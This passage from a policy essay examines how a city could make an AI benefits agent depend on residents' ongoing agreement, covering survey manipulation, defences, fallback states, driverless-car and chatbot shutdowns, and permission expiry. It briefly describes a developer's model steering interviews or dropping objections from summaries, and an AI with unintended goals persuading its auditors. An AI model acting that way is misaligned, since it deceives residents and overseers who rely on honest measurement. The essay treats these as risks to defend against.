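The problem is larger with a widely used chatbot, because residents may ask the chatbot itself whether to accept it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies with the most persuasive models could influence public disputes by choosing which positions the models will argue for. Some people also seem to use chatbots while answering surveys. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. This doesn't prove that they used AI, but a chatbot could help write survey answers about itself.

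The same conflict arises if the developer's model conducts the interviews or summarises the replies, since it can steer people with its follow-up questions and leave objections out of its summaries. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention the concern that an AI system with unintended goals could persuade the people auditing it, though they did not test this.

The survey can be kept separate from the benefits agent. The city could forbid the agent to mention the survey and have another organisation's staff conduct it by post. It could also assign a random group of claimants to caseworkers and compare their answers with those of people who deal with the agent. If the agent's claimants were much more favourable, the reason could be good service or persuasion, so the auditor would have to read a sample of the agent's messages. Keeping the comparison group costs money, but it also keeps some caseworkers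 in practice. Separation is much harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because it may be difficult to find people whose views it hasn't already influenced.

### Defences and what they cost

**Random selection** is the best defence against fake respondents. Pew picks home addresses at random and invites people by post, so nobody can volunteer. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* estimates that someone with five fake accounts could earn $30,000 a month from surveys that anyone can join, but only $22 from Pew's. A political manipulator wouldn't care about the money but would still have to get into the sample. With 50 fake accounts, a manipulator could add two points to an open online poll. To produce the same shift in a random sample of the city's 200,000 adults, a manipulator who can't influence the selection would have to change the answers of about 4,000 real people. Westwood agrees that samples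 drawn from addresses are probably immune to AI agents. Pew says these samples cost more because recruiting people this way takes time and labour.

X's new defence uses the same principle. Anyone can still rate a note, but X also calculates a second score from ratings it has requested from a sample of contributors, and doesn't show the note if the two scores differ too much. Selvam and colleagues estimate that sampling 1% of users would raise the cost of manipulating a note from about $30 to $3,000. A wealthy developer could still afford that for one important decision.

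**Identity checks** stop one person from answering as many people. But they exclude people without the right documents or a fixed address, who are probably more common among housing-benefit claimants than among other residents. They also don't stop people from selling access to real accounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts where people buy and sell identification numbers for Mechanical Turk workers. Tests for AI agents can catch some of what identity checks miss, but at the error rate Zhang and colleagues found, they would also reject about 24 of every 1,000 real people. Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the tests often, because knowing them in advance allowed the expert's agent to pass.

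**Secret ballots** protect claimants who fear losing their benefits, and they make bribery risky because the buyer can't check how anyone answered. The city can record who has replied and store the answers separately. But then it can't ask people to confirm their answers, which the California agency could do with its emails. A postal ballot is only partly secret, because a relative or landlord can watch someone fill it in.

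An **independent measurer** prevents the department from choosing a convenient date or discarding unwelcome replies. The city has to pay the measurer from a budget the department doesn't control. Outsiders need to be able to check the work, but publishing the method for them also helps manipulators. Selvam and colleagues could find the weakness in Community Notes because X publishes its code and ratings, which anyone planning an attack could also study.

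**Leaving the survey date unannounced** costs almost nothing. The auditor could draw the survey week by lot within each half-year, so campaigners would have to keep spending for months to be sure of influencing the result. But residents would have less reason to inform themselves in time, which matters if their answers are meant to authorise deployment. Announcing the month but not the week would be a reasonable compromise.

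The city could also require **several surveys** to agree, such as a postal one, a telephone one and a small in-person one. If all three have to reach 60%, a developer seeking approval must manipulate all of them, while a saboteur can block it by manipulating one. Even without manipulation, if each survey independently has a 10% chance of wrongly falling short, at least one will do so 27% of the time. Requiring only two of the three to reach 60% reduces the chance of a wrongful rejection to about 3%, and then either side has to manipulate two. Using several surveys doesn't help against persuasion, which changes all three results at once. Three surveys cost much more than one, so the city could run the second and third only when the first comes within five points of the threshold, where a small manipulation could change the outcome.

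## What happens when agreement is missing or lost

If residents never agree to the benefits agent, the city has nothing to undo, because caseworkers go on deciding claims. Losing agreement later is harder to handle, because families are already waiting for the agent's decisions. The city's rule for this case is "Caseworkers decide all claims". That works only if the city still has enough caseworkers, they can take over half-finished claims, and families can wait while they do.

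### Four tests for a fallback state

A fallback state is safe if it passes four tests:

- **It harms no one who depends on the system.** A family with an open claim still gets its rent money on time.
- **The operator can reach it from any point in operation.** It works when the agent has hundreds of claims open and half the caseworkers are on holiday.
- **The operator can reverse it.** If the trigger was a false alarm, the agent can resume work without lasting damage.
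- **It doesn't reward whoever caused the trigger.** Nobody gains by faking survey answers, sabotaging the agent or neglecting it. Honest objectors do get what they asked for, since that is the purpose of the condition.

These tests can conflict. A fallback that protects claimants from disruption may also protect a developer that let the agent's quality slip, especially if the city pays the full fee while the agent is idle. The city often won't know who caused a halt, so it should make sure neither the developer nor a competitor profits from one. It could suspend the developer's fee during the halt and refuse to give a competitor an emergency contract.

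### Six fallback states for a half-finished caseload

Suppose the city receives 10,000 valid claims a year, or about 40 each working day. Forty caseworkers used to decide them, each handling about one a day, but the city has kept only ten. On the day the agent loses its permission, it has 800 open claims. It hasn't started on some of them, and for others it has written to the claimant and is waiting for documents.

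The table lists six possible fallback states, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Fallback state | What happens to the claims | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze further expansion | The agent carries on but gets no new tasks or powers | It still decides claims without residents' agreement |
| Require human approval | The agent drafts each decision and a caseworker signs it | Overworked caseworkers may sign everything |
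| Return to an earlier version | An older agent that residents accepted takes over | It may not know this year's rent limits, and some residents object to any agent |
| Restrict to essential uses | The agent grants the clear claims and caseworkers decide the rest | Someone has to define "clear" in advance |
| Wind down gradually | The agent finishes what it has started and caseworkers take the new claims | The agent keeps working for weeks, and the deadline can slip |
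| Stop at once | Every open claim waits for a caseworker | Families go without rent money |

Stopping at once is the most severe option for the agent, and with ten caseworkers it is also the worst for claimants. Forty claims arrive each day and the caseworkers decide ten, so the backlog grows by 30 a day. After six months, or 125 working days, another 3,750 families are waiting.

Two of the milder options need far fewer people. If checking a draft takes a quarter as long as deciding a claim, ten caseworkers can approve all 40 drafts that arrive each day. Or if 30 of the 40 daily claims are clear grants, the agent can pay those while the caseworkers decide the other ten. Neither option leaves spare capacity for illness or a busy month.

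In this case, a gradual wind-down would only postpone the problem. The agent would need about four weeks to finish its 800 claims, and by then 600 new ones would be waiting for a caseworker. To avoid that backlog, the city would have to hand over new claims only as fast as it could hire people to decide them.

Any of these options can fail on a practical detail. If the agent gives a claimant two weeks to send a tenancy agreement and stops working before the document arrives, the reply may go to an inbox that nobody reads. The agent therefore has to keep records that let a caseworker take over any claim at any stage. The city can test this by having caseworkers take over a few claims each month.

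Another objection, this one of principle, applies to anything short of an immediate stop: the agent keeps working after residents have withdrawn their permission. The council can largely answer it by asking residents to agree to the fallback at the start. They might accept an agent that decides claims, together with a rule that it may draft decisions for up to six months if support falls. Residents would then have agreed to the drafting too, but only for those six months. Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that follows humanity's extrapolated wishes similarly included an orderly shutdown in case those wishes turned out to be against having such an AI.

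### When stopping is not safe: driverless cars

Driverless cars probably have the most detailed fallback rules of any AI system. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines levels of driving automation, uses the term **minimal risk condition** for a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A car might reach it by pulling onto the shoulder or returning to its depot, but the standard also allows it to simply stop in its lane.

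The law professor Bryant Walker Smith criticised this definition in a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022). If a car hits a deer and loses its sensors, stopping in traffic may be the best it can do, which the definition counts as a success. Smith would separate the attainable condition, which is the best state the damaged system can reach, from the expected condition, which is the state a working system should reach in that vehicle on that road. After the deer strike, the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, so a car that stops in its lane has failed. If the driveshaft breaks and no driver could reach the shoulder, the two conditions are the same.

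European law is closer to Smith's expected condition. As adopted in 2022, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* requires a fully automated vehicle to stop "in the safest possible place", given the traffic and the road. The United Nations adopted regulations on automated driving in June 2026, according to FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). Proposed guidance for UN rules still accepts stopping in lane as an end state, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

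On 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in their lanes at the same time in San Francisco. A substation fire had cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. The taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. At about 5 pm, these requests began to far exceed their usual number. Cars stood at intersections until staff got to them, and Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm.

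In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and after more than 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. The count of stops includes ordinary traffic delays, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars also got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

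A few badly placed cars can still do serious harm. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

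Waiting was a cautious choice for any single car, but most of the people harmed were not passengers. The fallback also depended on remote staff, who were hardest to reach when the most cars needed them. KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, or one for every 43. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. It has since given the cars more information about power cuts so they need confirmation less often.

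The benefits office could fail in the same way, because a trigger sends every open claim to the same ten people at once. Waymo did better once it wound down gradually, telling its cars to park and then bringing them back to its depots in waves. The halt was also easy to reverse, and most of the service resumed the next day. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that regulators and developers should plan together for overwhelmed remote staff and for cities that have come to depend on driverless cars.

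Driverless cars also do poorly on the test about rewards. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts that activists immobilised them in 2023 by placing traffic cones on their hoods. If a system stops whenever it encounters something it can't interpret, people who want it off the road are rewarded for obstructing it.

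### Withdrawing a chatbot

Switching off a chatbot should be safer than stopping a driverless vehicle, which can block an ambulance. Three cases suggest that it usually is, although people lose more than the operator may expect. None of these shutdowns began with a measured fall in public agreement, so the cases are evidence only about the effects of stopping.

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block also rose, as did the use of Tor, software that hides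 a user's location.

Their later analysis, of more than 36,000 programmers, found different effects. Less experienced programmers produced more and better code for a short time after the block, while experienced ones did less well on routine tasks. The average harm to programmers is therefore uncertain and was probably brief. The evasion matters more for an agreement condition. When one country halts a service that other countries still offer, some people keep using it without permission and lose whatever protection the authority wanted to give them.

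When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some because they treated GPT-4o as a companion. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so within days.

GPT-4o's replacement was more capable by most tests, so an operator that looked only at capability would have expected no harm. But people depended on GPT-4o's manner as well as its answers. Similarly, a claimant who is used to writing to the benefits agent at midnight in Somali may lose something when caseworkers return, even if the caseworkers decide claims just as well.

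OpenAI could quickly reverse its decision to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT because it was still running the model for other customers. An earlier version is available as a fallback only if someone maintains it, and it may have faults of its own. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. When the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it gave two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people.

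On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the time of the order as 5:21 pm. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

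A company that runs a model on its own servers can evidently withdraw it within hours. But Anthropic had no quick way to cut off only the users the order covered, so Americans lost access as well. For a fallback to apply only to some people or uses, the operator has to build the necessary controls beforehand.

Users had a tolerable alternative, because the order didn't affect Anthropic's other models, and competitors' models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available. They had also had little time to become dependent. Both models had been out for only three days (the German broadcaster DW reports that they were released on 9 June), so most people could presumably go back to what they had used the week before. A withdrawal after three years of use could have done much more damage.

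The order could also set a bad precedent. If one narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, is enough to get the model removed, competitors have a strong reason to look for one. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak. It objected that the technique was narrow and that the same standard would in effect stop every company from releasing new models. Anthropic did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and open legal process.

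### What nobody can recall

All of these halts were reversible because the operator still controlled the system and whatever people had used before it. A developer loses that control when it publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then keep a copy and remove its safeguards. An agreement condition for such a model can therefore work only once, before release. Even if 90% of people objected in a later survey, the only possible response would be a ban that is hard to enforce.

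Dismissing staff is slightly easier to reverse. The city can hire new caseworkers, but they need months of training and lack their predecessors' knowledge of difficult landlords and unusual leases.

The council can work out roughly whether to ask residents first. In the earlier comparison, keeping the caseworkers meant 200 more wrong refusals a year, so keeping them for six months while residents are asked means about 100 more. Suppose there is a 30% chance that residents will reject the agent after seeing it at work. If the city has already dismissed thirty of its forty caseworkers, going back to caseworkers for six months leaves 3,750 families waiting. The expected number of delayed decisions is therefore 0.3 × 3,750, or 1,125. Dismissing the caseworkers before asking is justified only if the council considers a delayed decision less than about 9% (100 ÷ 1,125) as bad as a wrong refusal.

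If the city keeps all forty caseworkers in the meantime, there is a good case for a trial, because residents can judge an agent better once they have dealt with it. The council should ask for their agreement before the first step it can't undo. That step is the release for open weights, but for the benefits agent it may be dismissing caseworkers, so residents should agree once before the agent starts and again before any dismissals.

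### Why a threat to stop gets weaker

A threat is credible only if carrying it out would still make sense when the time came. Each caseworker the city loses makes its threat to stop the agent less credible.

| Caseworkers left | Claims they can decide per day | Extra families waiting after six months without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 1,875 |
| 10 | 10 | 3,750 |
| 2 | 2 | 4,750 |

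Suppose the agent deteriorates and wrongly refuses one valid claim in five, or 1,000 in six months. The council can stop it the same day if it has forty caseworkers, but if it has only two, stopping the agent would leave 4,750 families without a decision. The council would then probably keep the bad agent running and hope that the developer repaired it. The developer can work this out too, so it has less reason to hurry or to keep its price down.

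Residents may also accept a poor agent as the lesser evil once nobody could replace it. The approval share would then rise as the city became more dependent on the agent, and the auditor could mistake the increase for growing trust. In Smith's terms, the gap between the fallback claimants should be able to expect and the one the city can attain would widen while the survey results improved.

Keeping forty caseworkers idle would cost as much as not having an agent, so the city has to decide how much dependence to accept. The milder fallback states require fewer staff. Ten caseworkers, a quarter of the former staff, are enough to approve drafts or decide the unclear claims, so the city can credibly threaten either measure. It could also keep ten caseworkers in daily practice by capping the agent's share of claims at three-quarters, a fixed version of the mixtures that Choo and colleagues studied.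 The city could test the plan by working without the agent for a week each year. It could also require the developer to deposit enough money to pay for temporary staff, so that the developer would bear part of the cost of a halt caused by its neglect.

California's experience with driverless cars supports giving regulators a range of measures, because a regulator is more likely to act on an early warning if acting doesn't mean closing the business. Until 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, and it took action against just two companies. When cars run by one of them, Cruise, blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the department got the company to halve its fleet voluntarily instead of suspending its permit. That October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and Cruise lost its driverless permit, which it never regained. Since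 28 April 2026, the department has been able to limit a company's fleet size, area or hours, or require a person in the car.

### Who may lift the halt?

The European regulation on automated vehicles allows a car to leave its minimal risk condition only after the system's own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. This rule works for a blocked sensor but is less suitable for lost agreement, because the department that runs the agent would be quick to conclude that residents agreed again.

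Italy and the United States ended halts in different ways. In April 2023, about two weeks into the block, the Italian authority published a list of what OpenAI had to do, including telling people how it used their data, letting them object, and asking users' ages. OpenAI restored access once it had met the main demands, and had longer to plan a stronger age check. According to Anthropic, the US Commerce Department's letter gave no details of its security concern. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the department lifted the controls after a review. Security may justify some secrecy, but without published conditions, outsiders can't tell whether the controls were lifted because the danger had passed or because the company had lobbied well.

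In California, a company can ask the department to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has corrected the problem. The benefits agent would need similar evidence and a new measurement of agreement, because engineers may fix the fault that upset residents without winning them back, or residents may lose interest while the fault remains. The city auditor should confirm that the fault is gone, and a new survey should reach the 60% needed to start the agent, not just the 55% below which it has to stop. The council could then have the agent draft decisions for a few months before letting it decide claims again.

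The rule also needs a date for that survey. Otherwise opponents could make a temporary halt permanent by never holding one, much as a legislated pause can outlast its purpose if nobody has to check whether its conditions hold. If the survey doesn't find agreement, the next should come at the normal interval, so that the department can't keep repeating the survey until it gets a "yes" by chance.

### Should permission expire?

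The city could let the agent run until residents reject it in a survey, or it could give permission for a fixed period and renew it only if residents agree. Both rules give the same result when a valid survey takes place on time. If the council cuts the survey's budget, the department delays the survey, or too few people reply, the agent keeps running under the first rule and loses its permission under the second.

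Expiry therefore gives the people who want the agent a reason to make sure the survey happens. Without expiry, the agent's critics would have to arrange the survey, and they usually have less money and less access to the council. Expiry also forces a decision in a city that has come to depend on the agent, where the council might prefer not to ask whether people still agree to it.

The main danger of letting permission expire is a sudden halt that nobody wanted. Families shouldn't lose their rent money because a computer fault ruined the survey, and opponents shouldn't be able to stop the agent by sabotaging the count. When permission expires, the city should therefore switch to a mild fallback, such as having a person approve every decision, and have perhaps 60 days to repeat the survey. If it still has no valid result by then, it should start winding down the agent at whatever pace its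 caseworkers can manage.

How often the city should ask residents to renew their agreement depends on how much people still have to learn about the system. The European Union renews conditional approvals of medicines every year. A standard approval lasts five years and usually has no time limit after one renewal. The city could ask every six months at first and every two years once support has been steady, but it should never make the agreement permanent. Evidence about a medicine accumulates, whereas residents can change their minds about an agent that works exactly as before, and the developer may have replaced its model several times since they last agreed.
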